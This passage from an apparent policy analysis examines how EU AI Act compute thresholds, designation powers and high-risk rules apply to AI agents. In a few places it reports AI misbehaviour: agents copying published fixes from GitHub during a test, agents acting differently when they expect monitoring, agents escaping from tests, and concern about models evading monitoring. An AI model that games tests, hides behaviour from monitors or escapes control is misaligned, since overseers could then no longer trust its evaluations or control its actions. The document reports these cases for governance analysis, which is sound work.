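Feedback also matters within a single run. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing a model to submit further answers raised its success rate by 9.3 points without feedback, and by 25.2 points with feedback on whether each earlier answer was correct. Newer models generally gained less from separate attempts. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues found that three of the most recent models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. For current agents, limiting the length of a run probably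 hides more capability than limiting the number of runs.

### Tools and scaffolds

Tools let an agent act, and they also raise scores on tasks that the model can attempt without them. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which did significantly better when given tools, without any further training. A count of training operations does not include the coding environments and web search that produce such gains.

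Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found by accident that web access can add to an agent's capability. Their early tests gave agents web access while they repaired public software projects. In 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent fetched the published fix from the code-sharing site GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut the network connection. Looking up the answer is cheating in a test, but an agent that does so at work has still solved the problem, and here the ability came from a network permission.

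The main experiment tested seven models in three scaffolds (also called harnesses) that people use for real work: Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent. Some runs were repeated with nothing changed to measure how much results vary by chance. No scaffold was consistently best. On the larger set of tasks, in eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds with the same model, scores were within 5 points of each other. On the hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed a median of 13% of outcomes, as did rerunning the same scaffold.

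In one exception, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not continue responses that had hit a length limit. In another, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks with a DeepSeek model. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which compared 66 combinations of model and scaffold, also found that the best scaffold depends on the model. Models that make more errors in their commands benefit more from a scaffold that catches those errors.

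Other studies report much larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a public leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in a more general one. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 gained up to 28 points at the harder level when Starace excluded runs affected by a software defect, and 14 points when those runs counted as failures. But the simplest scaffold used a different web tool from the other two, which accounts for some of the gain. The results contradicted Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold.

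Liu and Han's results are the better guide to what happens when a company replaces one good coding scaffold with another, because they measured chance variation and the large studies mostly did not. For strong models on software tasks, the change usually makes little difference. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that mini-SWE-agent, about 100 lines of code, came within a point of a far more elaborate scaffold when both used Claude Opus 4.5. But a poor match between model and scaffold can still hide much of what the model can do, so a regulator who gets a low score in one scaffold cannot tell from it how the model would perform in a better one.

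### Several agents

One of Starace's scaffolds divided the work among a planner, an actor that used the tools, and a rater that reviewed progress, all using the same model. At the harder level, this scaffold beat a single agent for the Claude models but not for Gemini or GPT-5.5, so dividing a job among agents does not reliably raise capability.

When working as a team makes models more capable, compute thresholds don't count the gain because they apply to each model separately. For example, three models trained with 5 × 10^24 operations each stay below the EU threshold of 10^25 even when they work together, although their combined training compute is 1.5 × 10^25.

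### Inference inside training, and distillation

Ord distinguishes inference at deployment, which serves a user's request, from inference during training, which produces material for training a model. The chips may do identical calculations in both cases. When the office agent uses 100 million tokens to work on a firm's disputed invoices, the computation doesn't count towards any threshold. In the EU, it would count towards a new model's total if a developer had a model use the same number of tokens on invented disputes and trained the new model on the results.

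Inference during training can turn a run-time gain into a lasting one. Ord illustrates this with AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that Google DeepMind developed in 2017:

1. The model played 25,000 games against itself, with a search program that used it thousands of times to look ahead before each move. The search made its play much stronger and much more expensive.
2. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the moves that the search had chosen, so that it could find them with less computation.
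3. The improved model went back into the search, which now played better still, and the cycle began again.

After 40 days, the program had a rating of 5,185 with search, far above the best human players. Without search, it still reached 3,055, the level of a professional. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen a laboratory succeed with this cycle for language models, and he was unsure whether it would work.

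Distillation similarly transfers ability from a large "teacher" model to a smaller "student", which learns from the teacher's text or from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Meta used distillation for the smaller Llama 4 models.

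The computation behind a student model trained on a teacher model's output includes the student's own training, the teacher's generation of that output, and the teacher's original training. The EU and the states treat the generation step differently. Epoch AI notes that rules typically leave out the teacher's original training, although it largely determines what the student can learn.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that distillation and related methods can cut the compute needed for a given capability by up to a factor of ten. They describe a developer that trains a large model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a distilled model that falls below it. In California, the unreleased model would make the company a frontier developer, but the distilled model would not be a frontier model.

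One proposed remedy is for the law to cover every model distilled from a teacher above the threshold. Another is to lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models. The first rule needs no estimate of how much compute distillation saves, but it would cover small models that learned only a little from a large one. The second relies on an estimate drawn largely from models much older and smaller than those in today's agents. Both rules would depend on developers disclosing which teachers they used.

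### The three gaps in "The Inference Gap"

In *The Inference Gap*, a poster at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Caparelli Piochi argues that rules based on training no longer match how models gain capability, and names three gaps: threshold decoupling, evaluation staleness and reasoning opacity.

Threshold decoupling means that a developer can train a model below a compute threshold and make up the difference in capability with inference. The poster's example is DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly a third of the EU threshold, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. The example shows that a capable model can fall below the threshold, but it is weaker evidence that inference made up the difference, because DeepSeek had specifically trained R1 to reason at length. Epoch AI reports that in an early version of the model, reinforcement learning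 with a fifth of the pre-training compute raised the score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. The EU counts those operations toward its threshold, and R1 stayed below it partly because that stage of training was so efficient. Counting inference compute as well would not have solved that problem.

The evaluation staleness gap arises when a developer tests a model with one inference budget and customers later run it with a larger one. AISI's results are strong evidence of this gap, at least in hacking. As Ord notes, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires developers to account for inference compute, but they still have to guess how much their customers will use.

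Some providers hide a model's intermediate reasoning from outsiders, and visible reasoning does not always reflect what determined the answer. This opacity makes it harder to find out afterwards why an agent made a payment, but it does not affect which side of a threshold the model falls on.

Caparelli Piochi argues that agents widen all three gaps, because one task can involve hundreds of calls to the model, and testing single calls doesn't show what they achieve together. The poster describes a hacking agent whose model scores below the danger level when tested alone. With code execution and web search, the agent can look for weaknesses, try attacks and read the latest reports of security flaws. The case is hypothetical, but it fits the measured effects of tools and longer runs.

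### Can inference compute exceed training compute?

The poster also states that an agent's total inference compute can far exceed the compute used to train its model. The example model from the previous section, with 200 billion active parameters and a training run of 1.8 × 10^25 operations, makes this easy to check. At about two operations per parameter and token, a task of 100 million tokens, twice AISI's limit, costs

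2 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^8) = 4 × 10^19 FLOP

The training run used 450,000 times as much compute. Even a run of a billion tokens, which AISI mentions as the most a recent model used to rebuild an existing program from scratch, takes only 4 × 10^20 operations. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as running the model, so the totals are equal only once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. For this model that is 45 trillion tokens, far more than any single task uses.

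These figures are rough. Token counts overstate the computation because agents resend much of the same text to the model at every step, and providers store earlier calculations instead of repeating them. However, the formula leaves out some of the extra computation that very long texts require.

The claim does hold for a large number of agents taken together. Suppose the office agent uses 50,000 tokens, or 2 × 10^16 operations, per invoice. It would use as much compute as the training run after 900 million invoices. A firm with 200 invoices a month would need 375,000 years to process that many, but a million such firms together would need only four and a half months.

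The total compute an agent uses across all its tasks reflects how many people use it. An agent that processes many invoices handles the last one no better than the first. Its capability depends on the compute available for each task, which is tiny compared with the compute used in training but can still determine whether the agent succeeds or fails.

### Proposals to count inference compute

Pistillo and Villalobos make the most concrete proposal, which is to convert unusually high inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the model's total. They estimate that raising inference compute two to three orders of magnitude above the normal level saves about two orders of magnitude of training compute, and that in mathematics and programming, raising it five to six orders of magnitude saves three to four.

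The paper's example is a model trained with 10^24 operations, with a normal inference level of 10^11. A developer that uses 10^15 instead adds two orders of magnitude to the training total, bringing it to 10^26, which is over the EU threshold. (The paper calls the increase in inference three orders of magnitude, but it is four.) The baseline is a bigger problem. For a model of that size, 10^11 operations is roughly the compute needed for a single token, so an ordinary answer of a thousand tokens would already be a thousand times above normal. The rule would need a standard length for a normal request, and there is no obvious way to choose one for both chatbots and agents.

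If regulators set the baseline at a thousand tokens, a programming task that used 100 million tokens would be five orders of magnitude above it and would count as three extra orders of magnitude of training compute. A model trained with little more than 10^22 operations could then cross the EU threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that hundreds of models exceed 10^23 operations and even more exceed 10^22, and that regulators would struggle to monitor how people use them. They add that the loophole is expensive to exploit, because the developer or its customers pay for the extra compute on every request.

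A more basic difficulty is that inference compute, unlike training compute, is unknown at release, because it depends on how other companies and their users later use the model. The same model might use 50,000 tokens on an invoice in one firm and 100 million on a software project in another, so it has no single inference figure to put into a legal definition. A developer that publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download may never see the usage. A cloud provider could more easily measure the total across all users, but that total would mainly identify popular products.

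Other proposals avoid measuring actual use. Caparelli Piochi would have providers declare the largest reasoning budget that a customer can set for one call. This figure is known at release, and a regulator could check it against the provider's technical specifications and logs. But it does not limit an agent's total reasoning, because the scaffold can make another call as soon as the last one ends. Ord considers a lower training threshold, such as 10^24 operations, for models whose developers have trained them for high-inference use. A developer would know before release whether the lower threshold applied to its model. Ord recognises that this would make the rule more complicated and its boundary less clear. Nearly every model that now powers an agent has had some training of this kind, so the lower threshold would probably become the general one.

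Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, suggests that regulators monitor inference compute, along with data and algorithmic advances, for information rather than as a legal trigger. Caputo also doubts that the AI Act's phrase about cumulative training compute can cover new sources of capability unless regulators stretch it "quite far". LawAI, in its *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, accepts that any threshold will become obsolete, partly because of distillation and inference scaling, and asks for definitions that governments can update quickly. Faster updates would help with distillation but would not produce a usable inference figure for a model that nobody has deployed.

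Inference compute is easier to deal with in a capability test, because the tester chooses the budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of budgets, so that readers can see whether the score was still rising when the test stopped. This costs more than reporting a single score, but the cost of one run is not prohibitive. At AISI's average of $10 for attempts limited to 50 million tokens, a billion-token attempt would cost around $200. However, testers need many tasks and several attempts at each, and some testers will still stop too early. Ord suggests classifying models by tests of this kind that assume a large inference budget. The AI Act already allows this through the European Commission's power of designation, but California's SB 53 does not.

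## Designating models for capability, autonomy and tool use

A model can be classified as having systemic risk under the AI Act even if its training used far less than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out two conditions, either of which is enough. Point (a) covers a model with high-impact capabilities, "evaluated on the basis of appropriate technical tools and methodologies". Point (b) covers a model that the Commission decides has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model meets point (a).

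Recital 111, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A developer whose tests put a model at that level must notify the Commission, however little compute the training took. But the Act sets no test or passing score, so a developer below 10^25 can easily conclude that its model doesn't qualify. Point (b) lets the Commission decide otherwise, a power that the European Commission's *Recital 111* page presents as a complement to the threshold.

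### The criteria in Annex XIII

The Commission has to consider the seven criteria in points (a) to (g) of Annex XIII of the Act. The first three are the model's number of parameters, the quality or size of its training data, and its training compute, which can be indicated by estimates of cost, time or energy. The fourth is the model's types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences. The last two concern the number of users.

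Point (e) matters most for agents. It covers benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it adapts to new ones, its "level of autonomy and scalability", and "the tools it has access to". According to the European Commission's service desk, autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation.

The wording on tools is awkward because a model has no tools until a scaffold supplies them. The criterion plausibly covers the tools that model providers offer alongside their models, such as web search and code execution. It is harder to apply to the bank connection that another company builds into the office agent. The most workable reading is that the Commission assesses how well the model uses the tools it is given, which testers can measure.

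The user criteria are also unclear about whom to count. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the internal market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. If 12,000 small firms subscribe to the office agent, but only the agent's builder has an account with the model provider, the number of business users could be 12,000 or one, depending on whether the agent's subscribers count. Even if they do, the presumption applies to only one criterion, and the Commission must still make an overall assessment.

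### From alert to designation to challenge

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. The panel consists of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026. An alert leads to a designation in these steps:

1. Members of the panel suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. These are the two grounds for an alert on the European Commission's *Article 90* page. If the members need more information, one of them can ask for a formal request to the provider, with the backing of a third of the panel, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains.
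2. The panel votes. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), an alert needs a simple majority of the members, which is 31 if all 60 seats are filled.
3. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act on it or close it. If the office asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the information arrives.
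4. If the AI Office goes ahead, it informs the AI Board, where the member states sit. It can then demand documents, evaluate the model or ask the provider to take measures.
5. The Commission decides on designation using the criteria in Annex XIII. The Act sets no deadline for this step.
6. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and only for "objective, detailed and new reasons", according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. If the Commission maintains its decision, the provider has to wait another six months to ask again. It can also ask the EU's courts to annul the decision.

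The designation clause in Article 52 mentions only alerts about a concrete risk, so an alert that just reports a model with frontier-level capabilities does not quite fit it. This has little practical effect, because the Commission can still designate the model on its own initiative after reading such an alert.

There is no public record of the Commission designating a model this way. Article 52 also requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but none appears to be public as of early December 2026. This is partly because the panel is only six months old and the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August. Many of the obvious candidates also probably exceed 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption already covers them. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models escaping control, the difficulty of monitoring them, and AI that improves itself, but the Commission's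 page on the panel lists no alert.

### What systemic-risk status requires

Once a model has systemic-risk status, its provider has the same duties whether the status came from compute or from designation. The provider can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary and has a Safety and Security chapter for these models. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

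The Code requires every such provider to assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the provider must also look for other risks that stem from the model's high-impact capabilities, significantly affect the EU market and can spread through products built on the model. An office agent paying an invoice twice is not such a risk, but the provider must consider that a model able to read a mailbox, learn how a supplier writes and send convincing replies could also run a large fraud campaign.

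Providers must evaluate what the model can do in practice, including with tools and a scaffold. The evaluation has to go beyond single questions and answers, and might examine how the model behaves as part of an agent that takes a series of actions towards a goal. The Code also lists learning during use and collusion with other AI systems as things to consider. Independent evaluators take part, and the provider compares the results with risk tiers it defined in advance, adding a safety margin for uncertainty. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider has to restrict the model or withhold it.

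The provider documents this work in a model report for the AI Office. The report describes the model and its expected uses, justifies the conclusion that the risks are acceptable, and identifies foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For a model that powers agents, an obvious example is access to more powerful tools. The Code also requires providers to allocate responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risks, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out. All of these responsibilities lie within the model provider, not with the agent's builder.

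Monitoring continues after release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that, at a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the AI Office explained that this monitoring can include analysing how people use a model. For the office agent, the model provider could see the model's request for a payment of €1,840, because the request passes through its servers, but not whether the goods had arrived or whether the bookkeeper had read the invoice before approving it. When people download a model's parameters and run the model themselves, the provider sees none of this.

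The Code lists some safeguards specifically for agents but does not require them. Point 7 of Measure 5.1 mentions techniques for "safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as ways to identify models, specialised communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. The measure's other examples include filtering training data, fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests and releasing it in stages. Providers choose measures in proportion to the risk, so they can comply without any of the agent techniques if other measures are sufficient. None of the three agent techniques is an approval point like the office agent's €500 rule, which the scaffold enforces.

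### Measuring how long an agent can work

Points (a) and (b) of Article 51 both depend on measuring capability. For agents, the best-known measure is the time horizon published by METR, a research non-profit that tests advanced models. AISI's figures on hacking used the same idea. METR's method has four steps:

1. Skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in programming and AI research, and METR records how long each task takes them.
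2. An agent attempts the same tasks several times.
3. METR fits a curve that shows how the agent's success rate falls as the tasks get longer.
4. The task length at which the curve passes 50% is the agent's time horizon.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task in human working time. An agent with a horizon of 12 hours may finish a 12-hour task in 40 minutes, or fail at it. A simple form of the curve is

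success rate = 1 / (1 + t/h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the time horizon. For an agent with a horizon of 12 hours, this gives 50% on a 12-hour task, 80% on a 3-hour task and 20% on a 48-hour task. METR also estimates how steep the curve is, which this version leaves out.

In METR's figures as of March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon, at about 12 hours, followed by GPT-5.2 at about 5.9, Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 and Gemini 3 Pro at about 3.7. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so its best result more than doubled in three months. These models are now several releases old. According to the title of a later METR post, capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". One difficulty is that to measure a horizon of two weeks, testers need many tasks that take people two weeks or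 more, and somebody has to do them first.

Now suppose a law gave systemic-risk status to any model with a horizon above 8 hours. Opus 4.6 would be covered and Opus 4.5 would not, but several choices by the tester could reverse either result:

- **Success rate.** On the simple curve, a horizon of 12 hours at 50% success is a horizon of 3 hours at 80%. The law would have to specify which one it meant.
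- **Budget.** AISI's best models went from about 2 hours to 14 on hacking tasks when the token limit rose, which is enough to cross the line without any change to the model.
- **Scaffold.** The largest gap that Liu and Han found between two scaffolds on their hardest tasks was 14 percentage points. If an agent solved 43% of 8-hour tasks in one scaffold and 57% in another, the simple curve would put its horizon at about 6 hours in the first and 10.6 in the second.
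- **Effort.** Testers can rewrite instructions, repair a tool that keeps failing or let the agent try again. A developer that wants to stay below the line has a reason to do none of this.

A model can also affect its own test results. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research indicating that agents may appear to follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently when they don't, so a test may not show how an agent will act in deployment.

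A law could prescribe the tasks, scaffold and budget. Results would then be comparable, but the official scaffold would soon be out of date, and developers could train their models for the official tasks. It makes more sense to use the time horizon as evidence in an overall assessment, as Annex XIII does with benchmarks. The Commission could then ask for results with several scaffolds and budgets and check whether they agree.

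A long time horizon is also different from a high level of autonomy on the Feng scale. An office agent that could work alone for two days still has low autonomy if it asks the bookkeeper before every step. Point (e) uses the word "autonomy" without distinguishing between the two, but it presumably refers to the ability to work alone, since it concerns a model.

### The measures Anthropic proposed

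In December 2026, Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss curve and discussed loss as a basis for common limits on AI development. One drawback he gives is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises two others: developers can shift the figure by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test, and a limit on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

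Kaplan's data show how much loss can miss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, where higher is better. The comparison between OpenAI's models is starker:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
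| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss but scores 12 points below o3. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and let the more capable model through.

Anthropic proposes to track several measures together: a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. It also plans to share data with OpenAI and other developers. These proposals are for pacing development, but the data could also serve as evidence for designating a model. Overall capability is close to what Article 51 means by high-impact capabilities, and the ability to evade monitoring is directly relevant to loss of control.

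The third measure is hard to check from outside. METR had unusually good access to the company when it examined this measure for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it. A regulator could obtain the confidential material, but it would have the same difficulty interpreting it and would have to defend its conclusion against a provider that disagreed.

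### The AI Office's powers and staff

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from model providers, evaluate their models and request access to them. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, and refusing an information request is enough for a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Before imposing a fine, the Commission must notify the provider of its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond, under the procedural rules on EUR-Lex.

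The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier mentioned these measures on 11 September 2026, after agents had escaped from tests, and said they were reserved for "extreme cases".

So far, the Commission has mainly requested information. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the first formal requests were about how providers protect their models against security threats, whether they allow independent testing, and how they monitor models after release. The requests went to more than 30 recipients, according to the Agence Europe report that Soares links to. These questions are relevant to agents, but they do not require the Commission to decide whether a model below the threshold has systemic risk.

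The unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If Kumar and Manning's forecast of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 is right and the unit doesn't grow, each person would have about three to eight models to cover. The AI Office can bring in outside help, and one of its calls for tenders includes a contract for evaluating the safety and security of agents. But searching for capable models below the threshold adds to the work on models above it. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office has the legal powers it needs but requires more political backing, resources and expertise. By October, the Commission faced wider criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

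### How far designation makes up for the compute threshold

In principle, designation solves the main problem with a fixed compute threshold. The Commission could use test results to designate a capable model that stayed below the threshold, as DeepSeek-R1 did. It could do the same for models that gain their ability through distillation or perform far better with a large inference budget. The three state laws have no equivalent provision.

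Designation is slow, however, because each vote, evaluation and decision takes time, and only the AI Office's response to an alert has a deadline. Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 after three months, so if a designation took six months, many customers could already have moved to the next model. A new model with its own training run would need its own decision. Agents that let the customer choose a model supplier can switch from a designated model to another almost instantly.

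The Commission also has a lot of discretion. It "may" designate a model using seven unweighted criteria, and a provider below the threshold cannot predict its decision. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act builds uncertainty about general-purpose models into the law, rather than resolving it, by making systemic risk a flexible and uncertain legal category. Some flexibility is unavoidable if the power is to cover cases that a fixed number misses. The Commission could make its decisions more predictable by publishing the required list and explaining which test results it regards as equivalent to high-impact capabilities. A first designation with detailed reasons would help more than either measure.

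Even with more staff and clearer criteria, designation would still apply to a model, while much of the risk depends on the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone combines the model with a particular scaffold, tools and working environment. They also argue that some protections work best in the model, such as preventing it from producing prohibited content, because each agent builder would otherwise have to add its own. Designation suits those protections but does little to control what an agent is permitted to do. If a builder connects the office agent to a bank account and removes the €500 limit, the model's status does not change, the builder gains no duties under the Code, and the model provider may never learn of the change.

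## When an agent's intended use makes it high-risk

The AI Act's strictest rules for AI systems apply to high-risk systems. An agent's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, regardless of its model's training compute or test scores.

Suppose the small firm with the office agent advertises for a second bookkeeper, and forty applications arrive in the mailbox the agent already reads. A manager asks the agent to rank the applicants by suitability and invite the best five to an interview. The agent needs no new tools, because it can already open attachments, write mail and edit the calendar. But recruitment is a high-risk use under the Act, so the firm and the provider need to know whether the request has made the agent a high-risk system or it was one from the day it went on sale.

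### Two routes into the class

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the two routes to high-risk classification in Article 6 of the Act. Article 6(1), the route for products, applies to an AI system that is a safety component of a product under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on machinery and medical devices, or that is itself such a product. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent organisation checks the product before sale. In *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), ACT, a trade association for small software developers, asks the Commission to state plainly that a system is not high-risk under Article 6(1) if its maker may carry out the check itself.

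The product route does not cover the office agent, because neither paying invoices nor ranking applicants is a safety function in a regulated product. It could cover a clinical agent built on the same model. In an example from Nannini and colleagues, an agent that suggests diagnoses from patient data falls under both the medical device rules and the AI Act if its intended purpose meets the definition of a medical device.

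Article 6(2) is the route for stand-alone systems, and it matters more for office software. It refers to Annex III, which has eight areas:

1. Biometrics
2. Critical infrastructure
3. Education and vocational training
4. Employment, management of workers and access to self-employment
5. Essential private services, public services and benefits
6. Law enforcement
7. Migration, asylum and border control
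8. Justice and democratic processes

Only the specific uses listed under each area count, although the Commission can amend the list through a delegated act and must review it every year. Point 4(a) covers recruitment and selection, including systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The manager's request fits this point exactly, because the Commission's first example of a high-risk recruitment system is a tool that produces rankings such as "top 5 candidates".

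Some of the office agent's more ordinary work comes close to other points in Annex III. If a customer wants sixty days to pay, the agent may check whether the customer is able to. Assessing a company's credit is outside Annex III, but assessing a sole trader's personal finances is covered because a sole trader is a natural person. The European Commission would exclude a check on a sole trader that uses only business data. Refusing a request for leave falls under point 4(b) because it affects the terms of someone's employment, whereas setting lunch breaks within a shift is an everyday operational decision. The agent can also compare quotes from freelance electricians without coming under Annex III, as long as it does not in effect judge the electricians themselves.

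Classification also depends on whom the agent serves. If one of the forty applicants had used an agent to rank vacancies and improve a CV, that agent would fall outside point 4(a), because the applicant controls it and the employer never sees its output.

### Dates and the status of the guidelines

The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 and August 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. If a manager asks for the ranking in December 2026, no high-risk duty will apply to the agent for another year.

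The Act generally covers systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after a cut-off date, which the Commission's draft still gives as 2 August 2026. In its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), BSA, an association of business software companies, asks for 2 December 2027 instead, to match the postponement.

The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and accepted comments until 23 July. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of the year as the target for adoption. There was no sign of a final version in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), which reviewed the Commission's latest steps under the Act on 24 November. The Commission's interpretations could therefore still change, and even the final guidelines will not bind the courts. But the law firm Jones Day,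 in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), expects national authorities to use them as a benchmark.

### The exceptions in Article 6(3)

Under Article 6(3), the provider of a system with an Annex III use may exempt it from the high-risk class if the system meets at least one of four conditions. The table shows how these conditions apply to recruitment, mostly using the Commission's examples.

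| Condition | Task that could qualify | Task that would not |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Narrow procedural task | Proposing interview times, or checking a professional licence against the official register | Labelling applications "useful" or "less useful" |
| (b) Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in a recruiter's finished assessment | Replacing the assessment with a substantially different one |
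| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them | Auditing anonymised hiring decisions for bias | Using past decisions to propose a new assessment |
| (d) Task that prepares an assessment | Converting file formats or sorting degrees into standard categories | Scoring candidates for suitability |

All four conditions are meant to cover systems that do not materially influence the outcome. The Commission wants them read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, warns that the exceptions could be narrower than many providers expect. However, a system that meets a condition needs no separate assessment of how risky it is. The exceptions do not apply to AI in Annex I products.

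A provider can claim an exemption without a regulator's advance approval, but it must assess its own system, document why the system meets a condition, and register it in an EU database. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can later disagree, order corrections, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. BSA asks for a transition period in which authorities would not treat honest mistakes as circumvention.

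The exceptions never apply to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve evaluating them. Ranking applicants by suitability is profiling, because it predicts how well each would do the job, so a provider that offers its agent for this purpose cannot use the exceptions. The ranking would not meet any of the four conditions either.

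Requests that fall between filing and ranking are harder to classify. Suppose the manager asks the agent to mark everyone with at least three years of bookkeeping experience. BSA argues that this is a narrow procedural task if a human recruiter set the criterion and reviews the result. The Commission's draft treats systems that compare a candidate's experience with the selection criteria as high-risk if the result can restrict access to a job. The Commission has the better argument when a language model does the comparison. One applicant may have kept the books part-time for six years, and another for two years as part of a broader job. The agent has to judge what counts as three years' experience, and its judgement determines whose application the manager reads.

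### Human approval does not change the class

In the Commission's view, human involvement "has no effect on the classification" under Article 6(2), because it cannot change the purpose the provider intends for the system. An agent intended to rank applicants is therefore high-risk at every level of the Feng scale, even if it has an approval point.

Human involvement may help a provider, but only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural or preparatory, or that the system merely improves work a person has finished. The provider cannot obtain an exemption just by requiring somebody to approve the output.

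The distinction between recommendations and decisions therefore matters much less here than in the definition of an AI system. A system that ranks candidates is high-risk if its ranking is a main input to the recruiter's choice, even if the recruiter is free to overrule it. The Commission takes the same approach to managing workers, where a system can count as making decisions that a person formally takes if that person relies significantly on its output.

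ACT disagrees, and argues that human involvement should support an exemption if it is genuine and can change the outcome. BSA would exclude tools whose outputs need substantive human interpretation. These positions have some merit, since a manager who reads all forty applications before looking at the ranking relies less on the agent than one who just clicks "invite". But the provider cannot know which kind of manager will use the agent, and a manager who sees only the top five has not reviewed the decision to exclude the other thirty-five.

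Approval settings are also easy to change, as Anthropic's figures for Claude Code showed. If approval determined the class, an agent could become high-risk just because a user got tired of approving its actions and turned approval off. The Commission's rule avoids this, although it gives providers less reason to build good approval points into agents near the high-risk boundary.

### Agents that work in chains

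A provider could also try to split the ranking into harmless tasks. One agent turns each CV into a row in a table, a second compares the rows with the job advertisement, and a third books interviews with the highest-ranked applicants. Taken separately, the first agent's task looks preparatory and the third's procedural.

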